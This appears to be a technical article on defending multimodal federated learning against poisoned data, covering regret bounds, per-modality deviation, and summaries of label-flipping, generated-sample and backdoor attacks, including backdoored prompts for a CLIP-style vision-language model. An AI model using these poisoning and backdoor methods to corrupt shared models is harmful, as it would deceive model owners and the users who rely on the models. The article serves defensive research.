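# Defending federated learning against poisoned data by limiting the deviation in each modality

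## Federated training, multimodal models and regret

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and were thinking of phones, which hold photographs and typed text that would improve a model but are too private or too large to copy to a data centre. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, report that the method is now used for next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit ratings for small firms at WeBank.

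In federated learning, the server cannot check the clients' data because it never sees them. A client whose data are bad, because of a broken sensor or an attacker, still sends updates that change the shared model. Some models take several kinds of input at once, such as images and text, and bad data of one kind may do most of their damage in the part of the model that handles that kind. A server could therefore try to limit the damage in each part separately. Evaluating such limits requires measuring how well the model learns over time (regret) and how far bad data push it (deviation).

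### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. In the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging, the server picks a random fraction of the K clients and sends them the current parameters w. Each chosen client splits its data into small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the other way. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A client may go through its data several times before it returns its own version of the parameters, w_k. The server then takes a weighted average,

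w_new = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w_k

where n_k is the number of examples on client k and n is the total. A client with three times as much data has three times the weight.

Suppose the model has a single parameter, now at 1.0, and the learning rate is 0.1. Client A has 100 examples and computes a gradient of 2; client B has 300 and computes −1. After one step, A's parameter is 0.8 and B's is 1.1, and the weighted average is 1.025. The server would have reached the same value by averaging the two gradients first (−0.25) and taking one step itself. This equality holds only when every client takes one step, because with more steps each client computes its later gradients at a different point. Federated averaging takes the extra steps because communication with phones is slow, and McMahan and colleagues report that it needs 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the one-step version.

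McMahan and colleagues averaged two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was far worse than either network when the two started from different random parameters, but it had a lower loss on the full training set than either when they started from the same parameters. This is why the server begins each round by sending everyone the same model.

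Clients' data usually differ, and so do their honest updates. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of hospitals that specialise in different diseases and phones that photograph cities in one region and countryside in another. These differences, called heterogeneity, make defence harder because an unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data.

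McMahan and colleagues named corrupted updates as a practical problem and set it aside. In the two-client example, if corrupted data change A's gradient from 2 to 42, the average gradient goes from −0.25 to 9.75, and the parameter becomes 0.025 instead of 1.025. Client A has a quarter of the weight, so a quarter of its error passes into the average, and a plain average puts no limit on the size of that error.

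### Encoders, head and blocks

A modality is one kind of input, such as images, text or accelerometer readings. In *Multimodal Online Federated Learning with Modality Missing in Internet of Things*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a federated model for M modalities. Each modality has its own encoder, a network that turns raw input into a short list of numbers (features). A single head, also a network, combines the features of all the modalities into a prediction. Every client trains the same encoders and head. In a revised version of the paper, Wang, Liu and colleagues explain that a separate encoder can learn features suited to its own type of data.

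The paper's example is human-activity recognition on the UCI-HAR dataset, which holds 10,299 samples from 30 people who carried a smartphone while walking, climbing or descending stairs, sitting, standing or lying down. The phone's accelerometer and gyroscope took 50 readings a second, and each sample covers 128 readings per axis. The accelerometer data go into a convolutional network, which detects local patterns in the signal. The gyroscope data go into an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step. Each encoder produces 128 features, and a head with two fully connected layers uses these features to predict one of the six activities.

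With two modalities this model has three groups of parameters, or blocks: the accelerometer encoder, the gyroscope encoder and the head. In general there are M + 1 blocks, and the gradient of client k splits in the same way,

G_k = (G_k^0, G_k^1, …, G_k^M)

with the head as block 0. The split costs nothing. An average works on each parameter separately, so the server gets the same model whether it averages whole gradients or averages block by block. It can therefore treat the gyroscope block of a client differently from the rest of that client's update. Wang and colleagues already use the split for broken sensors: when a client's gyroscope fails in some round, the client's gradient for that encoder is zero and its other blocks train as usual.

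### Online learning and regret

In online learning, new data arrive in every round and the model must adapt to them, whereas ordinary training goes over a fixed dataset many times. Wang and colleagues consider a smart factory where K workstations monitor the production line with cameras, microphones and temperature sensors. In each round, every workstation collects new data, takes E gradient steps from the current shared model and uploads the result. The server averages the results with equal weights, since every workstation collects the same number of samples, and broadcasts the new model.

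To imitate this with UCI-HAR, Wang and colleagues gave each of five clients a store of 2,000 samples and a working set of 500. In every round, 20 new samples from the store replace the 20 oldest in the working set, so each sample, including any bad one, leaves after 25 rounds. The effect of bad samples on the parameters may last longer.

Regret measures how well an online learner does. Let Θ_t be the shared model in round t and F_t(Θ) the loss of a model Θ on that round's data, averaged over the clients. Over T rounds,

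Reg_T = Σ_t F_t(Θ_t) − Σ_t F_t(Θ_best)

where Θ_best is the single fixed model with the lowest total loss over all T rounds. Nobody can find Θ_best during training, because that would take data from the future. It serves as a yardstick in proofs, and in experiments Wang and colleagues report test accuracy instead. If a learner's losses in three rounds are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the best fixed model would have had 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the regret is 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6, or 0.2 per round.

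Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average regret per round tends to zero. The table compares a regret of 10√T, which is sublinear, with the same regret plus a constant loss of 0.2 in every round.

| Rounds T | Regret 10√T | Average per round | Regret 10√T + 0.2T | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 120 | 1.20 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 3,000 | 0.30 |
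| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 210,000 | 0.21 |

In the first case, total regret keeps rising, but the learner's average performance approaches that of the best fixed model. In the second case, average regret settles at 0.2. A penalty for corrupted data matters most when it has this second form.

For clean and complete data, with one gradient step per client and round, Wang and colleagues prove that

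Reg_T ≤ K‖Θ_1 − Θ_best‖² / (2η) + ηTK(M + 1)L² / 2

L limits the size of the gradient in each block, and the factor K appears because the theorem adds up the clients' losses, while the definition averages them. Larger steps shrink the first term, which reflects the distance from the starting model to the best one, but increase the second, which reflects the error that each step can introduce. A learning rate η of 1/√T balances the two terms. For example, when T = 10,000, η is 0.01, and both 1/(2η) and ηT/2 equal 50, which is √T/2. With this rate, the whole bound grows like √T, as in the first case of the table.

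This result has two limits that also apply to anything built on it. The proof assumes a convex loss, roughly one shaped like a single bowl, but the losses of the networks in the UCI-HAR example are generally not convex. Regret also depends on whose data enter F_t. If the sums include poisoned samples, a learner can match the best fixed model on those samples and still do badly on clean ones.

### The threat model

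A threat model describes an attacker's abilities, knowledge and goals. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who control a client, attackers who control the server and outsiders who intercept messages. Poisoning comes mainly from clients, and the defences against it run on the server, so they depend on the server being honest.

Attackers can corrupt a client's update in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the client's training data, but the client still follows the training procedure correctly. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the client's software and sends a fabricated update, which need not come from any data. Zhang and colleagues also describe hybrid attacks that do both. Usage varies, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also count altered model parameters as data poisoning.

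Data poisoning limits the attacker to updates that some training data could produce, while model poisoning allows any update. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Back to the Drawing Board* with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. A model poisoner can send 1,000 instead, which no choice of data would produce. In their experiments on a dataset of handwritten characters, with plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, while model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered it to 73.4%.

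The share of clients an attacker can control depends on the kind of federation. A cross-device federation has thousands to billions of clients, such as phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison the data of up to 0.1% of them and take over the software of up to 0.01%, whereas earlier studies assumed 20 to 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. In a cross-silo federation, the clients are at most about a hundred organisations, so even one malicious client is a much larger share. It would be 20% of the five clients in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

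Shejwalkar and colleagues also found data poisoning completely ineffective in cross-silo federations, even against plain averaging, which is a serious objection to worrying about it at all. But they studied only attacks meant to cause general damage, on three datasets that each had a single kind of input. Their result therefore leaves open what happens when an attacker concentrates on one of several modalities.

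A data poisoner in a deployed system usually sees neither the model in training nor the other clients' data, because a phone makes predictions with a different model from the one it trains. A model poisoner sees the shared parameters whenever the server picks one of its clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues infer that a data poisoner cannot adapt its data to the model from round to round, and they treat data poisoning as done once, before training. With streaming data, however, an attacker with access to a sensor can corrupt every new batch in the same way, without knowing anything about the model.

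An attacker may want to lower accuracy on all inputs or to cause one chosen error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign with a certain sticker for a speed-limit sign. Lower accuracy on all inputs increases the loss on many samples, which raises regret. A chosen error on a rare input may hardly change regret, and an error on inputs that never occur in the training stream does not change it at all. Low regret is therefore weak evidence that no targeted attack has taken place.

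The theory comes closest to applying when a minority of clients have corrupted data in one or more modalities, every client runs correct training software, the server is honest, and the attacker wants to cause general damage. A theorem about noise might be relevant to this kind of poisoning because a client with a noisy sensor also trains correctly on bad data.

### Client deviation and aggregate deviation

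Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Modality Quantity and Quality Imbalance in Multimodal Online Federated Learning*, extended the framework from missing data to noisy data. They compare the gradient that a client computes on noisy data, G̃, with the gradient G that it would have computed on clean data, and assume that in block m no single coordinate differs by more than ρ_m:

|G̃ − G| ≤ ρ_m for every coordinate of block m

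This number is the client deviation. A single value covers all clients and rounds, so the client that deviates most determines it. The largest ρ_m over all blocks is the maximum deviation, ρ_max. Wang and colleagues state the assumption for sensor noise. Applying it to poisoned data is an inference that requires a finite ρ_m for whatever the attacker puts into the data.

The aggregate deviation ε_m is the distance, in block m, between the update the server applies and the average of the honest clients' updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues use the same distance, measured over the whole model, as the quantity an attacker tries to maximize.

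As an example, five clients compute gradients for one coordinate of the gyroscope block. The four honest clients get 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.0. The fifth would have computed 1.0 on clean data but computes −4.0 on poisoned data, so the client deviation is 5. If the server takes the plain average, it gets 0, and the aggregate deviation is 1. If it takes the median, it gets 1.0, and the aggregate deviation is 0, although the client deviation is still 5.

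ρ_m also differs from ε_m in that it limits each coordinate, while ε_m measures a whole block. A block with D coordinates can move by up to √D · ρ_m in total even if no coordinate moves by more than ρ_m. With 10,000 coordinates and one poisoned client among five, the plain average can be up to 100/5 = 20 times ρ_m away from its value on clean data. Heterogeneity also adds to ε_m. If the fifth client's clean gradient had been 3.0, the plain average of the five clean gradients would have been 1.4, which is 0.4 away from the average of the other four even without poisoning.

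Corruption on the clients determines ρ_m, and a server that combines updates more carefully changes only ε_m. The theorem of Wang and colleagues contains ρ_max but no term for a defence on the server. Removing a poisoned client, or repairing its features before it computes a gradient, can lower ρ_max directly. Taking a median of the updates or limiting their size cannot, so the claim that such a rule reduces regret needs a further argument in which ε_m replaces ρ_m.

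## How poisoned data changes client updates

Poisoned samples reach the shared model only through the gradients that a client computes from them. The chain rule of calculus shows which part of a sample affects which block. For one sample, let h be the features that the encoders produce, p the probabilities that the head gives to the classes, and y the label, written as a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. With the usual cross-entropy loss and a head of one layer, the gradients are

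head: e · hᵀ

encoder m: J_mᵀ · W_mᵀ · e

where e = p − y is the prediction error. W_m contains the head's weights on the features of modality m. J_m describes how those features respond to the encoder's parameters, and it depends on the raw input of that modality alone. A head with more layers adds factors to the second formula, but the error still passes through the head to every encoder.

### Flipped labels and corrupted readings

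A flipped label changes nothing in the formulas except two entries of y, so the error e changes only for the true class and the false one, by exactly 1 each. In the head, only the weights that feed these two classes get a different gradient. In encoder m, the change depends on how much the head's weights for that modality's features differ between the two classes. If the head gave the gyroscope features the same weights for sitting and for standing, a flip between these two would not change the gyroscope encoder's gradient. The weights usually differ, so a flip usually changes the gradient of every block.

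Corrupted readings from one sensor enter one encoder. They directly change that encoder's gradient, because J_m depends on the readings, and they also change the gradient of the head weights that multiply its features. The other encoders still receive clean readings, but their gradients change indirectly, because the corrupted features alter the prediction p and therefore the error e, which enters the gradient of every block. With this head, each entry of e lies between −1 and 1, so the indirect effect is bounded, while the direct effect can grow with the size of the false readings.

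A model with four parameters shows the difference. Each encoder multiplies one reading by one weight. The head multiplies each of the two resulting features by a weight and adds the products, and a logistic function turns the sum into the probability that a person is walking. All four weights and both readings are 1, so the sum is 2 and the probability is 0.88. The correct label is "walking". An attacker either changes the label to "standing" or changes the gyroscope reading from 1 to −3.

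| Gradient of | Clean sample | Flipped label | False gyroscope reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer encoder | −0.12 | 0.88 | −0.88 |
| Gyroscope encoder | −0.12 | 0.88 | 2.64 |
| Head weight on accelerometer feature | −0.12 | 0.88 | −0.88 |
| Head weight on gyroscope feature | −0.12 | 0.88 | 2.64 |

The flipped label shifts all four gradients by 1.00. The false reading shifts the gyroscope encoder's gradient by 2.76 and the accelerometer encoder's by 0.76. A reading of −30 would shift the gyroscope encoder's gradient by about 30, but the accelerometer encoder's by only 0.88. A false gyroscope reading of 5 supports the correct answer and shifts each gradient by less than 0.12.

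These shifts are for a single sample. The client averages over its samples, then the server averages over clients. If a tenth of a client's samples are poisoned and the client is one of five, the poisoning changes the average gradient in a single step by a fiftieth of the mean shift per poisoned sample. The client deviation ρ_m measures the shift after the client's averaging but before the server's.

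*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) also treats flipped labels as a shifted gradient. It studies softmax regression, which amounts to a one-layer head without encoders. The attacker may flip only a fixed share of the labels in each round and picks the flips that turn the gradient furthest from a chosen direction, so the harm depends on which labels change as well as how many. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) points out that label flipping is not necessarily the worst form of data poisoning, because it leaves the inputs unchanged.

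### Label flipping in experiments

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020). They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and airplanes) and Fashion-MNIST (70,000 grey-scale pictures of clothing in ten classes). They divided the training images at random among 50 clients, and the server averaged the models of five clients in each of 200 rounds. The malicious clients relabelled every image of one class as another, for example all dogs as cats, and otherwise trained normally. They needed no knowledge of the model or of the other clients' data.

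Tolpegin and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 2% to 50% and measured recall, the percentage of test images of a class that the model recognises. With a single malicious client (2%), recall for dogs did not fall. With 10% it fell by 8 percentage points, with 20% by 25 and with 30% by about 50. At 40% the model recognised no dogs, although 60% of the dogs in the training data still had the right label. Yet overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, because dogs make up a tenth of the test images.

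With 10% malicious clients, recall for the eight classes that were neither source nor target of the flip changed by at most 0.34 points in the three CIFAR-10 settings, while recall for the source class fell by about 6 points. This fits the formula for the head, in which a flip changes the gradient of the weights for only two classes. Tolpegin and colleagues also used the head weights of the source class to tell malicious clients from honest ones.

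The damage varied with the data. With 30% malicious clients, recall for dogs fell to 19.7%, whereas the Fashion-MNIST model still recognised 58.2% of coats when malicious clients relabelled them as shirts. It was also hard to predict which label flip would do the most damage. Relabelling airplanes as birds was often more harmful than relabelling dogs as cats, even though a clean model rarely mistakes airplanes for birds and often mistakes dogs for cats.

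The harm depended heavily on when the malicious clients took part. When they took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model soon recovered and usually ended as good as one trained without poisoning, though a few runs on CIFAR-10 needed another 50 to 100 rounds. When they took part only after round 75, recall fluctuated from round to round. If five of 50 clients are malicious and the server picks five clients at random each round, about 42% of rounds include at least one malicious client. A malicious client in the last round lowered the final recall of the source class by an average of 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on Fashion-MNIST. Malicious clients did more harm when they made themselves available more often than honest ones.

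The timing of poisoning affects final accuracy and regret differently. If a model recovers from early poisoning, its final accuracy doesn't suffer, but the losses from the poisoned rounds still count toward its regret. A poisoned final round can ruin the deployed model while adding only one term to the regret.

These results are compatible with Shejwalkar and colleagues' finding that data poisoning hardly harms realistic federations. A single malicious client among 50 had no effect on the recognition of dogs, and large effects appeared only when at least a fifth of the clients were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues also used a different measure, overall accuracy, which falls only slightly when the model loses one class in ten.

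### Noise and generated samples

Other attacks change the inputs but not the labels. The simplest add random noise to real samples. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, argue that such noise is easy to notice because it has no statistical relation to the data. Their own attack, VagueGAN, uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces samples and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They weaken the second network so that the first produces blurred, noisy images that still resemble the client's own data. Each generated image replaces a real one and takes its label. The attack covers every class, unlike a label flip between two classes.

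A newer attack replaces the adversarial network with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this attack with the older methods in a simulation with 100 clients, 20 of which trained in each of 200 rounds. The malicious clients controlled only their own data. The table gives the shared model's accuracy, in per cent, when 30% of the clients were malicious. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and in the last column the clients held different mixtures of classes.

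| Poisoning | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, different mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 76.3 | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| Flipped labels | 98.1 | 72.9 | 46.7 | 41.4 |
| Heavy noise | 98.1 | 73.1 | 48.6 | 43.0 |
| VagueGAN | 97.5 | 71.9 | 39.4 | 35.1 |
| PCDM | 97.1 | 71.7 | 37.3 | 37.2 |

On the digits, no attack did much harm, even when nearly a third of the clients were malicious. On CIFAR-100, flipped labels lowered accuracy by 9 points and generated samples lowered it by 16 to 18. The differences are smaller when few clients are malicious. At 5%, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 55.7% to 53.0% with flipped labels and to 52.1% with PCDM. Sun and colleagues describe PCDM as the most effective attack throughout, but VagueGAN did slightly more damage in several of their CIFAR-100 tests, including the one in the last column.

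The generated samples' effect on the updates may matter more than the extra loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues projected the clients' updates onto two dimensions. The updates from flipped labels lay far from those of honest clients. The updates from VagueGAN lay among the honest ones but unusually close together, because the network produces samples with little variety. Those from PCDM were scattered like the honest ones. Two dimensions leave out most of an update, so this does not prove that the full updates were similar. But it suggests that a client can lower accuracy without sending an unusually large or small update. A defence that limits only size would then barely reduce such an update.

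The noise rows are the closest measured case to a corrupted sensor, but they come from models with a single kind of input, so they cannot show how the damage divides between encoders. By the formulas above, generated samples in one modality would act like corrupted readings, disturbing their own encoder directly and the others through the error. An attacker who generated samples in every modality would disturb every encoder directly.

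### Backdoors and poisoned prompts

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image, to some training samples and gives them a false label they choose. The trigger affects the gradient of the encoder for its modality through the input, and the false label affects the gradients of every block through the error. The model learns to make the chosen mistake when the trigger is present and continues to do well on other inputs. The client's clean samples pull its update in the same direction as other clients' updates.

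In a multimodal model, an attacker can place triggers in several modalities. Lai, Wu and Lin studied federated models for industrial devices with different kinds of sensors in *Bad-MFL*. They argue that a trigger in a single modality can fade during training because such models check whether the modalities agree in meaning, and an image with a trigger may contradict the clean text or sound that comes with it. Their attack therefore uses two triggers with related meanings, each in a different modality. It succeeded in up to 89.04% of cases, which they report as 56% more than the baseline attack, and the backdoor lasted throughout training even when the clients' data differed strongly.

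*When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) found that combining triggers from several modalities did not reliably strengthen a backdoor attack. It studied multimodal diffusion models, without federated training. The effect came largely from the triggers in a subset of the modalities, and the others did almost nothing. The two results concern different kinds of model, so they do not contradict each other, but they have different implications for a defence that treats each modality separately. If one modality carries most of the backdoor, most of the deviation may be in one encoder and the head. Two linked triggers could instead spread it over two encoders, leaving less to detect in each. Neither work measured the deviation in each block, so both implications are inferences.

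Some federations start from a large vision-language model such as CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give matching pictures and captions similar features. The clients keep both encoders fixed and train only a prompt, a short list of vectors that goes into the text encoder with the name of a class. The server averages the clients' prompts. In *BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), malicious clients trained prompts that work normally on clean images but match images with a hidden trigger to a false description. The attack succeeded in more than 90% of cases with few malicious clients and little loss of accuracy on clean images.

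BadPromptFL goes beyond data poisoning as defined here, because the malicious clients add a backdoor term to the loss they minimise. Limiting the deviation of each encoder separately would have no effect on this attack. The encoders are fixed, so their deviation is zero, and the attack changes only the prompt, which all clients share and which links the two modalities.

There is much less evidence for sensors such as accelerometers. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) reviewed attacks on contrastive learning, the method CLIP uses to train encoders by comparing samples, and found no solid work on backdoors for sensor data. They report that poisoning less than 0.1% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor in centrally trained image encoders, and that a small share of malicious clients was enough in a federated one. Every later task that used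 the encoder inherited the backdoor.

### How much weaker data poisoning is than model poisoning

A model poisoner can send every gradient that poisoned data could produce, so data poisoning can never do more harm than model poisoning with the same knowledge. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls this reduction of data poisoning to model poisoning trivial. It is harder to determine how much less harm data poisoning does. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while a typical network has far more parameters, so the gradients of single images can fill only a small part of the space of all gradients.

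Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that under certain conditions the difference disappears. ("Byzantine" is the usual term for clients that may send anything.) Their setting is personalised federated learning, in which each client k keeps its own model θ_k and the server holds a shared model Θ. Training minimises

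Σ_k L_k(θ_k) + λ Σ_k ‖Θ − θ_k‖²

The first sum measures how well each personal model fits its client's data, and the second keeps the personal models close to the shared one. A client sends the server only the gradient of its term in the second sum, which pulls Θ towards θ_k.

The theorem has four main conditions. The losses L_k must be convex, and the learning rate must be constant. Each honest client must be able to learn its own preferred model as precisely as desired if it has enough data, whatever the other clients do. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this property local PAC* learning and prove it for linear and logistic regression. Finally, the gradients that the model poisoner sends must converge. Under these conditions, if such an attack can bring the shared model to some target, then a client that only changes its data can bring the model arbitrarily close to that target, and the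 reverse also holds.

The proof uses a fixed false model θ_k as an intermediate attack. If a gradient converges to a fixed value, it has the same effect as a false model that pulls on Θ with the same strength. The attacker can then build a dataset by using this model to label many random inputs. By the third condition, honest training on enough of these data recovers the false model. The client therefore follows the procedure correctly but sends the server almost the same gradient as the model poisoner would.

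In a test on handwritten digits, ten honest clients held 60,000 correctly labelled images, and the attacker wanted the model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. A version of the attack that used only poisoned data worked with 2,000 samples. But the gradient attack failed when Farhadkhani and colleagues replaced the squared distance in the second sum with the unsquared distance, which limits how much any client can influence the model.

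The theorem also implies that known limits on defence against model poisoning apply to data poisoning. If F of N clients are malicious and the honest clients' preferred models lie up to a distance d apart, no algorithm can guarantee a shared model closer to the honest average than d · F/(N − F). With one malicious client among five, the limit is d/4. The limit grows with d, so poisoned data can move the shared model further when the honest clients differ more. If half the clients are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee any bound on this distance.

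The equivalence applies only in part to multimodal online learning. It concerns the model at the end of training, while regret adds up the losses along the way, so two attacks that produce the same final model can have different regret. It also sets no limit on how many samples the attacker needs, whereas a client in Wang and colleagues' experiments trained on 500 at a time. Deep networks generally fail the third condition, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function, so the data do not determine a single preferred model. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that the theory essentially covers the last layer of a network when all earlier layers are fixed, if the attacker can find an input that produces any given list of features. In a multimodal model, this would cover the last layer of the head on top of frozen encoders.

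The evidence for whole networks is experimental. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) lowered the accuracy of neural networks, but lists as a limitation that the loss of accuracy was not much larger than the share of poisoned data. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) obtained a much larger effect by giving the data poisoner the usual advantages of a model poisoner. Its attacker knows the current parameters, has similar data of its own and can make new poisoned images at every step whose gradient imitates a harmful one.

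On CIFAR-10, with plain averaging and poisoned images making up 1% of each batch, training collapsed in three of four runs. Malicious gradients at the same level reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is no better than guessing. The two attacks differed much more with Adam, a common training method that rescales the gradient at every step. Malicious gradients still reduced accuracy to 10%, but data poisoning lowered the best accuracy only from 67.1% to 62.1%, even when poisoned images made up a fifth of each batch. Training then took 22 passes through the data, instead of 4, to reach its best result. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that data poisoning can be as severe as a gradient attack but succeeds less often.

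A data poisoner who cannot see the model, the kind Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, could not carry out this attack. But an intruder with access to a device's sensor and model parameters could approximate it without modifying the training software.

Bouaziz and colleagues also found that the attack was strongest when pixels could take any value, weaker when they had to form a valid image, and weakest when the image had to resemble a real one. A client's software can restrict sensor data in a similar way by rejecting readings outside the physical range. In the four-parameter example, a permitted range of −3 to 3 would rule out the reading of −30 and the shift of about 30 that it causes. If the readings and the model's parameters both stay within bounds, every gradient coordinate of an ordinary network has a maximum, so ρ_m is finite.

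## How the largest deviation enters the regret bound

Wang and colleagues need a finite ρ_m to extend their regret bound from clean data to noisy data. Their Theorem 1 covers clean data, Theorem 2 covers noisy data, and Theorem 3 covers data that are both noisy and incomplete. In Theorem 2, the maximum deviation ρ_max is multiplied by the number of rounds, so even a small deviation can dominate the bound over many rounds.

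### Theorems 1 and 2

Theorem 1 limits the regret when clients take E gradient steps per round on clean data:

Reg_T ≤ K‖Θ_1 − Θ_best‖² / (2ηE) + ηTKE(M + 1)L² / 2 + 2ηTDEK(M + 1)²φσL

D is the number of parameters in a block, which Wang and colleagues assume is the same for every block. The first two terms are the same as in the one-step bound, with ηE in place of η. The third term accounts for drift, the movement of a client's parameters away from the shared model during its local steps.

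The theorem has four assumptions:

- The loss is convex in the parameters.
- In every block, the gradient has a length of at most L.
- During a client's local steps, the gradient changes by at most φ times the distance that the parameters move.
- Every parameter stays between −σ and σ.

Theorem 2 adds a fifth assumption, that corruption changes no gradient coordinate in block m by more than ρ_m. The bound becomes

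Reg_T ≤ K‖Θ_1 − Θ_best‖² / (2ηE) + ηTKE(M + 1)L² + 2ηTDEK(M + 1)²φσL + ηTKE(M + 1)²D²ρ_max² + 2TDK(M + 1)σρ_max

With a learning rate of 1/√T, the first four terms grow like √T. The last term does not contain η and grows like T. Wang and colleagues write the result as O(√T + Tρ_max), a notation that leaves out constant factors. If ρ_max stays the same, the bound on average regret settles at a constant instead of falling to zero. That constant is

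2D(M + 1)σρ_max

per client and round, and it is the regret penalty. Wang and colleagues point out that the bound stays sublinear if an algorithm makes ρ_max shrink as T grows, which motivates their method for correcting features.

### From sensor noise to poisoning

Wang and colleagues proved Theorem 2 for sensor noise, which they assume enters while a client collects its data. In their notation, the readings change but the labels stay correct. The fifth assumption is more general. It limits only the size of the deviation, whatever its cause, so the noise need not follow a particular distribution or be independent from round to round. Poisoned readings and flipped labels also satisfy the assumption if they keep every gradient coordinate within ρ_m of its clean value. This extension to poisoning is an inference, and it also requires the other four assumptions. The server cannot check the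 limit, because it does not know what gradient a client would have computed on clean data.

Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, also ignore the cause of corruption. They study a single online learner whose gradients may be corrupted by outliers, wrong labels or malicious interference. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Mitigation Data Poisoning Attacks in Multimodal Online Federated Learning*, quantify the effect of poisoning attacks on learning and describe their work as the first systematic study of the subject.

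In Theorem 2, ρ_max is the largest ρ_m over the modalities, but the factor M + 1 also counts the head. The maximum must therefore include the head and the indirect effects of corrupted readings on the other encoders.

To imitate bad sensors, Wang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a tenth of the signal's power to one modality at a time, in half of the rounds. Test accuracy fell markedly on UCI-HAR and on MVSA-Single, a collection of social-media posts with images and text. They measured accuracy rather than regret or ρ_m, so the results confirm that noise does harm but don't test the size of the penalty. Gaussian noise has no largest possible value, so a finite ρ_m would have to come from a limit on the gradients themselves. For example, if the gradient in every block has a length of at most L on both noisy and clean data, ρ_m cannot exceed 2L.

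### Deriving the penalty

With one local step per round, the penalty follows from a short calculation. Let g be the average of the clients' clean gradients at the shared model Θ_t, and let d be the average of their deviations. The server then moves the model by −η(g + d). Let F_t be the loss on clean data and Θ_best the best fixed model for those data. For a convex loss,

F_t(Θ_t) − F_t(Θ_best) ≤ ⟨g, Θ_t − Θ_best⟩

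The brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The server does not know g, so the next step is to split the right-hand side into a part with the gradient that the server used and a part with the error:

⟨g, Θ_t − Θ_best⟩ = ⟨g + d, Θ_t − Θ_best⟩ − ⟨d, Θ_t − Θ_best⟩

The part with g + d behaves as it does without corruption. Expanding the squared distance between the new model and Θ_best gives

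⟨g + d, Θ_t − Θ_best⟩ = (‖Θ_t − Θ_best‖² − ‖Θ_{t+1} − Θ_best‖²) / (2η) + η‖g + d‖² / 2

When these are added up over all rounds, each distance cancels against the one from the next round, so the distance terms total at most ‖Θ_1 − Θ_best‖² / (2η). With a learning rate of 1/√T, this bound and the sum of the squared-gradient terms both grow like √T.

The error term ⟨d, Θ_t − Θ_best⟩ has no factor η to make it shrink. In block m, each coordinate of d is at most ρ_m. Each coordinate of Θ_t − Θ_best is at most 2σ, because both models' parameters lie between −σ and σ. Each of the D products in the block is therefore at most 2σρ_m, and the whole error term is at most

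2σD(ρ_0 + ρ_1 + … + ρ_M)

This is the sum form of the penalty for one client in one round. Replacing every ρ_m with the largest one, ρ_max, gives the maximum form, 2σD(M + 1)ρ_max. Multiplying that by the K clients and T rounds gives the last term of Theorem 2.

The error term is largest when the deviation pushes the model away from Θ_best in every coordinate and every round. If random deviations average zero in each round, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, the expected error term is zero and so is the expected linear penalty. Real sensor noise usually leaves some average deviation, because gradients do not depend linearly on the readings, but an attacker who keeps pushing in one direction can come closer to the worst case. In this respect, the bound fits poisoning better than the noise for which Wang and colleagues proved it.

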